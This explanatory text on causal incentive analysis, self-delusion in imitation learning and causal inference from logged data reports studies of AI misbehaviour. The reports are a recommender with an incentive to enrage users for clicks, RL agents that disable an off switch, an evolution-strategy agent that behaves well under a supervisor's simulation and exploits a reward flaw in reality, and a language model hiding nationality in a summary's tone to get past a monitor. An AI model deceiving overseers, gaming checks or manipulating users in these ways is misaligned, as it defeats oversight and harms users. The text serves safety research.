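An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is a counterfactual inside another one. Suppose the agent acts as it actually does, but X alone takes the value that some other decision d would have given it. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

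E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes.

On an icy day, the robot takes the side road and gets 7 points. Suppose it still takes the side road and loses 3 points for doing so, but arrives late, as it would have by the highway. It then gets −3 points instead of 7, so it has a control incentive on its arrival. On a clear day, swapping in its arrival by the other road changes nothing, because the robot is on time by either road. Making the same swap for the ice never changes anything, because the robot's choice of road doesn't affect the ice.

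The graph allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. The decision can't affect X unless a path connects it to X, and changing X can't affect a utility unless a path leads from X to that utility. When the whole path exists, we can create the incentive by making each variable on the path copy the one before it.

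### Why a recommender might change its users' opinions

In the best-known example from Everitt and colleagues, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and gets a reward for clicks. It sees a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's later, influenced opinions, and those opinions and the posts determine the clicks. The four tests give these results:

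| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Model of original opinions | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | not applicable | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Clicks | not applicable | not applicable | possible | possible |

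The original opinions matter to the algorithm, but it cannot change them or the model. It can change the influenced opinions, and it may have reason to because they affect the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up emotion would raise the click rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user starts out calm. News posts leave the user calm and outrage posts make the user angry. The user clicks on this share of posts:

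| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The algorithm gets 0.5 by showing news and 0.7 by showing outrage, so it shows outrage. If it showed outrage but the user's opinions were the same as if it had shown news, it would get only 0.4. Outrage therefore beats news only because it makes the user angry. Since 0.4 differs from 0.7, the algorithm has a control incentive on the user's opinions.

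Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no path to the reward. In the example, the algorithm gets 0.5 for news and 0.4 for outrage, so it shows news. It still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it has reason to find posts that suit the user.

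This works only if the prediction is about the original user. Repeatedly retraining the model on recent clicks would open a new path from posts, through influenced opinions, to the model and the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks on each post when a user sees that post on its own. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), uses a variant that rewards the clicks a user would have given after seeing only inert posts. Nobody can observe these clicks, but Carey cites work that infers them, under further assumptions, from gradual shifts in users' behaviour.

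The graph also shows a drawback of the redesign. The original opinions no longer have value of information, because the reward depends only on the model, so the algorithm has no reason to detect when the model misjudges a user.

### An absent incentive is not an absent effect

A missing path rules out an incentive for every choice of numbers that fits the graph, but a path that is present shows only that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. For example, if calm users also clicked on 0.7 of outrage posts, the graph would be the same, but the control incentive on opinions would disappear because outrage posts would get the same click rate whether or not users were angry.

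But the algorithm would still show outrage, and the user would still become angry. This anger would be a side effect, which instrumental control incentives exclude by design. Carey therefore adds the impact incentive, which exists if every optimal policy makes a variable differ from its value under some baseline policy by more than a chosen amount. The graph allows an impact incentive on any variable downstream of the decision, provided a utility is also downstream, so it still allows one on the user's opinions after the redesign.

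*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tests how much it helps to remove only the control incentive. Its general method computes the agent's reward as if the agent's action had no effect on a protected variable, and the recommender's fixed model of opinions is a special case. In a small example, an agent gets 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into a river and gets 10 points. The new objective calculates reward as if the push had not moved the person, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

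They also simulated recommenders, assuming that users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence a variable is therefore enough to protect it only if the variable can withstand unintended influence.

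### When someone overrides the agent's actions

A supervisor may sometimes replace a learning agent's action with a safer one. An agent that learned from this could comply, ignore it or try to prevent it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, used influence diagrams to compare four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Three of them estimate how much future reward each action will bring, but they make different assumptions about the action that comes next:

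- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that it will take the action its policy selects.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out, after any override.

The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those that earn more in total.

Langlois and Everitt give the override rule its own node, with an arrow into the policy because the agent may learn the rule during training. The policy has reason to respond to this rule only if the rule also affects the reward by a route that bypasses the policy. The problem that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa in effect solve has no such route, because both value actions as though no one would override them. The evolution strategy has an incentive to steer towards situations where overrides matter less, for example by disabling an off switch, and another to adopt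 a policy that doesn't trigger them. Empirical Sarsa has only the first incentive, because it accounts for overrides to later actions but not to the current one.

In one experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and got the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy and aborted the task, with a penalty of 3, if the policy exploited the flaw in simulation. The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs and the average reward implied by these payoffs. The last two columns come from separate grid-world experiments.

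| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 | yes | no |

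An agent that honestly completed the task in reality would get an average reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well under simulation and cheating afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see from their failures that there is a flaw.

The same indifference to overrides is harmful in the whisky experiment, where drinking whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore both kinds of interference. Designers can make Q-learning avoid the whisky by recording the action it selected instead of the one carried out, so that it treats the randomness as part of its environment. This works only if the interference depends only on the policy's choice in the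 current situation.

These results show that assuming optimality can mislead. Someone who drew the true diagram, including the overrides, and assumed that the agent maximizes reward would have wrongly expected Q-learning to disable the off switch. The diagram has to show the problem that the algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the problem it faces.

### How much depends on the drawing

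The graph must also have the right causal arrows, and data on how the agent behaves under different policies may not reveal them. Carey gives an example in which a variable W always copies a decision D, which is 0 or 1. In one model the utility is W + D, and in the other it is 2D, with no arrow from W to the utility. Every policy produces the same data in both models, yet only the first has a control incentive on W. To tell them apart, someone would have to set W to 0 while D is 1, which gives a utility of 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. Experiments like those for discovering agents can help, and Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know the arrows because they built the system.

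Even someone who knows exactly how a program works can draw more than one causal graph of it. Carey considers a Q-learning program whose action affects the next state of the world, which affects its reward. If we treat the program as an agent that maximizes reward, it has a control incentive on the next state. We could instead treat only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value as the agent. That estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program is the same in both graphs, and any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

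The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Measuring the strength of a control incentive would require the average of U(X_d), which combines the consequences of two different decisions on a single occasion. No experiment can produce that combination, so estimating the average requires further assumptions. Carey thinks future work will need either such assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

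Carey judges that the concepts have succeeded in organizing safety problems, since manipulating users and tampering with a reward function are both control incentives, but on different variables. The concepts have only partly succeeded so far in helping people design safer systems. For instance, to remove a recommender's incentive to manipulate users, its designers must know either how it influences users or how users' tastes would develop without it. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts and then looking for applications.

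### More than one decision

With several decisions, the incentives at one can depend on the policy at another. In Carey's example, a lock opens only when two dials, set one after the other, both show 9. If the first dial is at 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second. If the first is at 8, the second doesn't matter. The single-decision tests are still useful because if a test rules out an incentive when the other decisions are treated as chance variables, no policy at those decisions can create it.

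It is harder to tell when an observation matters. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete graphical test for problems with several decisions. The test covers "soluble" graphs, in which later decisions have access to all the important information from earlier ones. Many agents forget information or consist of parts that observe different things, so their graphs may not be soluble.

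*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies these cases. In its simplest example, a first decision-maker sees a coin and makes a choice. A second sees that choice but not the coin, and must name the coin's side. No existing test could determine whether seeing the first choice might matter. It can, because the first decision-maker can use the choice to signal the coin's side, which lets the second be right every time instead of half the time.

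This construction generalizes to a wide class of graphs. An earlier test by Lee and Bareinboim rules out any value for an observation if several conditions all hold. The new proof shows that one of these conditions is necessary. Whether the others are necessary remains open, so a graph may fail the test even though the observation never matters.

### From incentive to behaviour

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experimental check for language models in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so by the graphical test the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Their method, also called MONA, rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. This removes the control incentive on later states and rewards but leaves one on the overseer's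 opinion.

In one MONA experiment, a language model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. It scored higher than it could have without that information, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. Under MONA, the model did not score above that limit, and changing the nationality did not cause a sharp drop in performance.

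The incentive analysis also fits a variation that failed. Instead of using the overseer's opinion, the researchers gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the copy's loan decision. This created a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the reward, and the hidden signals came back.

The graph leaves out the tendencies a model had before this training, which may explain another result. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality openly, but it still kept nationality hidden. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and so rarely tried. For a similar reason, they don't claim that MONA guarantees good behaviour. It removes a reason to behave badly that training would otherwise supply, but a model may have acquired a tendency to do so elsewhere.

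It can also be unclear what counts as the utility. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested recent language models on six tasks and distinguished incentives that changed the payoffs from incentives that the prompt only described. The described incentives appeared to have no effect unless they were built into the structure of the task. Models also responded differently to the same incentive. On one task, the measured effect was −0.346 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and −0.159 for Claude Opus 4.7, although a diagram of the task would have been the same for both.

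## Why can an agent trained to imitate mistake its own actions for evidence?

The agents in the last section mostly learned from rewards. Others learn by imitation. They are trained on records of an expert at work to predict the expert's next action, and then they take the action they predict. Language models start out this way, by learning to predict text that people have written.

Suppose a company trains a new delivery robot on the old one's log but leaves out the ice sensor. In the log, 97% of highway trips were on time, but a robot that can't sense ice will manage only 80%. If the new robot still expects 97%, it is treating its own choice of the highway as evidence that the road is clear. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors self-delusions. Ortega and Daniel Braun first described the problem in 2010.

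### A prize, a frog and a random guess

In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A program watches many rounds and learns to predict which box the expert opens and what is inside, but nobody tells it beforehand where the prize is. Let θ, which is latent for the program, be the number of the box with the prize, and let a be the number of the opened box.

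The program predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize. Now the program has to play. Its model of the expert favours neither box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates its beliefs as it did when watching the expert, Bayes' rule gives

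P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / Σ P(a = 1 | θ) P(θ) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The program now assigns probability 1 to winning the prize, and it would have done the same after picking box 2, but its real chance of winning is 1/2.

The mistake is in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert opens box a when the prize is in box θ. This factor belongs in the formula only if whoever chose the box knew θ. The program didn't, so its pick is an intervention, which replaces the expert's rule with some rule Q(a) that does not depend on θ:

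P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (Q(1) × ½) / (Q(1) × ½ + Q(1) × ½) = ½.

Q cancels, so the pick leaves the program's beliefs about θ unchanged, and its chance of the prize stays at 1/2. When the box is open and the program sees the contents o, it can learn from them. The two ways of updating then differ by one factor:

- Conditioning on the pick: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

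So an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

This conclusion depends on the causal graph. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player chose, the arrow would run from the choice to the prize, and the program's certainty would be justified. The records of the expert would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show which formula the program should use.

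### How a bad first guess can last

The delusion does no damage in a single round, because the program has already made its choice, but in a longer task it affects the next choice. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator has a record of its own pulls and payouts but isn't told which arm is best.

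Suppose the imitator starts by pulling arm 3. Before the pull, it believes with probability 0.20 that arm 3 is best. Afterwards, the two formulas give:

| Result of the pull | Belief in arm 3 if conditioning | Belief in arm 3 if intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No payout | 0.33 | 0.08 |

If the imitator conditions on its own pull, it becomes more confident in arm 3 even when arm 3 pays nothing. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the missing payout divides them by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds double with every failed pull.

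To avoid this, the imitator should treat its past observations as evidence and its past actions as interventions. The machine produced the payouts, and its behaviour depends on which arm is best. The imitator produced the pulls without knowing which arm is best. (It still has to remember them, because a payout from arm 3 supports a different hypothesis from a payout from arm 1.) The probability of its next action is then

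P(next action = a) = Σ P(a | θ) · P(θ | do(past actions), past observations),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. This is an average of what the expert would do under each hypothesis, weighted by how much the imitator believes it. An easy way to sample from this average is to draw one hypothesis at random, according to current beliefs, and act as the expert would if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for such problems. People often adopt it as a rule of thumb, but here it follows from treating actions as interventions. The imitator tries various arms while it is unsure, and under broad conditions its behaviour approaches the expert's.

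This policy may not get there quickly. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) points out that it need not explore in the best way. Suppose players could pay a small fee to look into a box before choosing. An expert who knows where the prize is never pays, whichever box it is in. An imitator that always acts as the expert would under some hypothesis about where the prize is therefore never pays either, even though looking would help it.

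### From three runs to a hundred

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. With conditioning, the agent settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong one in another. In the third, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, for five payouts, and never tried the best arm. With interventions, the agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

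Three runs show what the error looks like, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. The agent found the best arm in four of the six runs, including all three intervention runs. If the method made no difference, the four successes would include all three intervention runs one time in five.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) provide much better evidence in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They ran a similar five-armed problem for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each of many noise levels. Imitators that treated their own actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Imitators that conditioned on their own actions as evidence succeeded at some noise levels and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. In a case where conditioning failed, the imitator kept pulling whichever arm it had tried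 first, and so did no better than chance.

The arithmetic above suggests why the boundary is sharp. When an imitator has settled on a wrong arm, its own pulls strengthen its belief in that arm and the poor payouts weaken it. Whichever effect is larger on average determines the long-run result, so a small change in the noise can reverse it. The arithmetic also explains why a more reliable expert can produce a worse imitator. If the expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.96 and each other arm with probability 0.01, every pull would multiply the odds by 96 instead of 6. Swamy and colleagues and Vuorio and colleagues both found that conditioning does the most harm when the expert is nearly deterministic and the environment is noisy.

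The imitators in Swamy's bandit used the exact formulas. Vuorio and colleagues also trained neural networks on the expert's pulls in the original version of the problem, repeating the training ten times. The networks' choices closely matched the conditioning formula and were much worse than the expert's. Ordinary imitation training reproduced the whole error, even with fresh training data at every step.

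Engineers had noticed something similar in self-driving cars. Programs with access to their own recent actions tended to repeat the last steering or braking command. Swamy and colleagues regard this as the same effect. They tested it on a simulated running robot. The expert was given the target speed, while the imitator was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. With ordinary imitation training, the imitator did worse when it was also given a record of its last five steps, even though the record should have helped it work out the target.

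### Asking the expert what it would have done

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that removes the error. It requires an expert who knows the latent cause and is available during training:

1. Choose θ at random and reveal it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. Have the learner predict the expert's next action, draw its own action from that prediction, and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in the same situation. Penalize the learner by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's answer.
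4. Discard the expert's answer and let the environment respond to the learner's action. Train the learner to predict this response as well, then repeat from step 2.

Ortega and colleagues call step 3 counterfactual teaching, because the expert gives an answer that nobody acts on. The method works because the learner chose all the past actions in this data without knowing θ, so those actions carry no information about θ beyond what the responses reveal. The best prediction from the history therefore treats the past actions as interventions. They prove that a sufficiently flexible learner that minimizes the penalty learns exactly this policy.

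In the slot machine example, arm 3 is the best arm in 1/13 of the training rounds in which the learner pulls it first and gets nothing. In those rounds, the expert names arm 3 as the next pull with probability 0.6 × 1/13 + 0.1 × 12/13, or about 0.14. In recordings where the expert itself pulled arm 3 first and got nothing, arm 3 is best a third of the time, and the expert pulls it again with probability 0.27. A learner trained on the recordings learns 0.27, which is correct after the expert's own first pull but too high after the learner's.

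DAgger, an older algorithm, also asks an expert about the situations a learner gets into, but to solve a different problem. A learner that makes small mistakes can drift into situations missing from the recordings, where it hasn't learned what to do. Better prediction of the expert reduces this problem but not self-delusion, which affects even a perfect predictor.

### Why more recordings don't help

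Often the learner has only recorded demonstrations and no expert to ask. Suppose it is training on a recording in which the expert pulled arm 1, but the learner samples arm 3. The recording doesn't show how the machine would have responded to arm 3, or what the expert would have advised next. The learner could switch to another recording that begins with arm 3, but the expert mostly pulled arm 3 when it was the best arm. Switching would therefore change θ as well and bring back the correlation that the method is supposed to remove.

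Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of actions and responses. The learner also needs some assumption about the latent cause. This is one case of a wider limit on what a learner can infer about the effects of actions from logged data.

Vuorio and colleagues show that a learner can compute the correct policy from infinitely many recordings if θ stays the same throughout each recording, and each recording is infinitely long and contains every action in every situation infinitely often. Each recording then shows both what the expert does and how the environment responds to each action under that recording's θ. The learner can compare the responses to its own actions with those in each recording, ignoring how likely the expert was to take the same actions. This works for the slot machine, where the expert sometimes pulls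 bad arms, but not for the prize-or-frog game, where the expert never opens the wrong box and so no recording contains a frog.

For more realistic cases, the learner first experiments in the environment without an expert. From these experiments, a neural network learns to infer the latent cause from how the environment responds. The network then labels the old recordings with its inferences, and the learner imitates the expert given those labels. On three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engines might be swapped, this method clearly beat ordinary imitation. It matched DAgger on two of the tasks and came close on the third.

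### When the latent cause is easy to see

Self-delusion disappears if the observations reveal the latent cause. If the program in the prize-or-frog game can see through the lids, it knows θ before it chooses. Its own pick then tells it nothing more about θ, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer:

P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)).

The error is also small if the observations come later but are very informative. If the best arm always paid out and the others never did, a single failure would rule out an arm, even if the agent had taken its own pull as strong evidence for that arm. Ortega and colleagues expect that in many practical tasks the observations are rich enough for self-delusion to matter little. It matters most when the expert knew something important that the learner can hardly observe.

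### Models that read their own output

A language model writing a long answer reads its own earlier words. It learned to predict text from people who often knew things that the text does not state, such as facts they had looked up or what they intended to say. Each word of such text is evidence about what the writer knew. When the model generates a word itself, the word only appears to be evidence of this kind.

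*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked about a research paper. The model doesn't know the author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author are usually right, so the model's own guess now looks like good evidence that Maxwell wrote it, and the model may go on to defend the claim.

In principle, the model should drop the factor for each word it wrote and keep the factor for each word the user wrote. But the same word can come from either, with a different meaning in each case. Ortega and colleagues therefore suggest treating a word and its self-generated version as separate symbols. This greatly increases what the model has to learn. A sequence of three yes-or-no symbols has 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol may also be self-generated. Chat systems do mark which turns are the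 model's own, so a model could learn to treat them differently, but only if its training rewards this.

### Training on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that further training can supply this without an expert. In their example, an expert trader knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades and the profits learns

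P(profit | buy) = Σ P(profit | buy, θ) · P(θ) · P(buy | θ) / P(buy) = 1 × ½ × 1 / ½ = 1,

where θ is the direction of the stock. If the model now trades by guessing and its developers retrain it on the results, its purchases no longer depend on θ, and it learns

P(profit | buy) = Σ P(profit | buy, θ) · P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The factor P(buy | θ) drops out, as it did in the prize-or-frog game. This works only if the latent cause varies independently of the model's choices and the new data show what really happened. The second condition explains why Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text merely confirms its biases. If the claim about Maxwell goes back into the training data uncorrected, the model learns nothing from its mistake.

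The experiment in the paper used a small model and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied. The model learned from games by experts who knew the whole code, so it came to expect the lock to open after it had flipped a few of the last five switches. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures.

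| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which it opened the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained on random play only | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure compares the model's predicted chance that the lock will open with the correct chance, and is zero if they agree. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.3863, the natural logarithm of 4. Retraining removed most of the false confidence, but the model hardly got better at opening the lock, since a better estimate of its chances doesn't reveal the code. Nearly all of its skill came from the expert games. Douglas and colleagues see this as a reason to train on demonstrations first and correct the delusion afterwards, which needs less data.

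They also describe a related error, in which the latent cause is the player's identity. In a card game, playing three diamonds in a row always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model trained on such players and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, as if a worse player were going to take over, even though the model itself would play perfectly after a diamond. Retraining it on its own winning games raises the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, then to 4/5, and so on towards 1.

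Douglas and colleagues suggest that methods for turning language models into assistants may correct both errors, because these methods also train a model on its own outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people's ratings of the outputs guide the training. By the argument above, this should correct the Maxwell error only if the raters check who wrote the paper. Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

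### Tests on recent language models

There are still few such tests. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models are influenced by their own earlier output, but none of them varies a latent cause or includes the strongest models of late 2026.

The closest experiment is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". When the model received no new information and its answer was hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When it could see the answer, it was overconfident by 0.21 on average and never changed its mind. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

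This is what self-delusion predicts, since the model's own guess adds no information. But the model didn't simply copy its earlier answers. In another task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and when the researchers presented a wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. That also fits the theory, because the question itself is enough to determine the answer. However, a general tendency to stay consistent would produce much the same results.

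Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this happened in larger models too. The result can be read as a case of the mistaken-identity error, in which the model treats a record full of mistakes as the work of a careless writer and continues as that writer would. Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were trained with reinforcement learning, did not show the effect, as Douglas and colleagues would predict. But these models also weren't shown their earlier reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues could not tell which difference explained the result.

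*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct artificial mistakes. The models learned to recognize these but did far worse on mistakes that a model had actually made, which supports the remedy of training on the learner's own actions. However, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model tested could sometimes recover from errors planted in its reasoning, including models whose developers had not advertised any training for this. The reasoning model R1 recovered best.

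False belief cannot fully explain such effects. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without the draft, while Nemotron models partly recovered. A model that has rejected a draft no longer takes it as evidence for the answer, so the draft must also affect the model in some other way.

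An experiment to isolate self-delusion would have to vary how much the writers of the training text knew. A model trained on text by well-informed writers should stick to its own guesses more than an otherwise identical model trained on text by writers who were also guessing.

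## What can logged data teach an agent about the effects of its actions?

More recordings do not always help an imitator that lacks the expert's information. This difficulty is not limited to imitation. Suppose the delivery company wants to know how often the robot would be on time if it took the highway every day, but its only data is the old log, which does not record the ice.

In the log, the robot took the highway and arrived on time on 72% of days, took the highway and arrived late on 2%, and took the side road on the other 26%. The log doesn't show whether the robot would have been on time by highway on those side-road days. If it had always taken the highway, it could have been on time on anywhere from 72% of days, if it would have been late on all the side-road days, to 98%, if it would have been on time on all of them. The log is consistent with every figure in that range, including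 the true one, 80%. Ten more years of records would make the 72% and the 98% more precise but wouldn't narrow the range between them.

### Why the log leaves a range

The robot's log is a typical case. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions, and the same is true of experimental data and questions about counterfactuals.

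The first half of the theorem holds even without the "almost". For any true model, another model produces the same observational data but predicts a different result for some intervention. When the observed variables are related, the proof builds this other model by letting one latent variable set all of them, so that none affects any other. For the robot, this latent variable would be a type of day that determines both the route and whether the robot arrives on time. Ordering the robot to take the highway would then change its route but not its punctuality, and it would be on time on 98% of days, as in the log.

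Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. One patient took the treatment and died. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, in which case this patient would have died anyway. Or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, in which case this patient would have survived without it. Both models predict the same result for every possible trial.

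Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. Much of the field is about finding which causal assumptions make it possible to answer questions that can't be answered from the data alone.

### When a log is enough

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes when an agent can learn the effects of its actions by ordinary prediction, because predicting an outcome from an observed action gives the same result as intervening to set that action. The agent must account for its own action and the full state of its surroundings, nothing unobserved may influence both the action and the outcome, and the data must cover the relevant actions and states.

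If the log did include the ice, the company could meet these conditions by treating clear and icy days separately. On clear days the highway always gets the robot there on time, and on icy days it never does. To find out what happens if the robot takes the highway every day, the company averages the two results, weighted by how common each kind of day is:

P(on time | do(highway)) = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

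This is the back-door adjustment. In general, with x for the action, y for the outcome and z for the observed confounders,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of z. Ordinary conditioning uses the same formula with P(z | x) in place of P(z). It weights the clear days by their share of highway days, which is 0.97, instead of their share of all days. The name refers to paths between action and outcome that begin with an arrow into the action, such as route ← ice → arrival. Adjusting for the ice blocks this path.

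Measuring the latent cause isn't always necessary. In the drug example from the first section, resistance to the disease affects both treatment and survival, but the doctors see only hypertension. Adjusting for hypertension is enough, because resistance affects treatment only through hypertension.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can make the estimate worse. Suppose the log records whether the robot skidded, and it skids exactly when it takes an icy highway. Adjusting for skidding would then give 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.98, which is far too high. Skidding is a consequence of the route, and the adjustment is valid only for variables that the action doesn't affect. The analyst can't tell from the log alone which variables these are, and so has to assume a causal graph. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), warns that one often can't test such assumptions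 with the available data.

Even with the right graph, logged data may not determine an action's effect if a confounder is latent. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and the same observational data, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

The adjustment also needs some days when the robot took an icy highway, and the log has them only because the robot makes mistakes. A perfect robot would never take an icy highway, so its log would have no data for calculating P(on time | highway, icy). An agent may therefore learn less about the effects of its actions from a log of flawless decisions than from a log with errors.

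### A casino that passes inspection

When a confounder stays latent, the usual remedy is a randomised trial. But a trial can be perfectly correct about average effects and still miss the best policy. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Sensors detect whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Together these determine which machine the gambler feels drawn to, although the gamblers don't know this. The law requires each machine to pay out at least 30% of the time. The casino sets the chances of winning as follows, and all four cases are equally common:

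| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Chance on machine 1 | Chance on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | off | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sober | blinking | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| drunk | off | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Someone who watches the gamblers will see them win 15% of the time on either machine, the average of 0.10 and 0.20. State inspectors assign gamblers to machines by coin flip and find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the average of its whole column. That rate meets the legal minimum, so the casino passes inspection, even though its ordinary customers win only half as often. Because the two machines have the same payout rate in each set of data, neither set helps an agent choose between them. Standard bandit algorithms did no better than a coin flip at making that choice.

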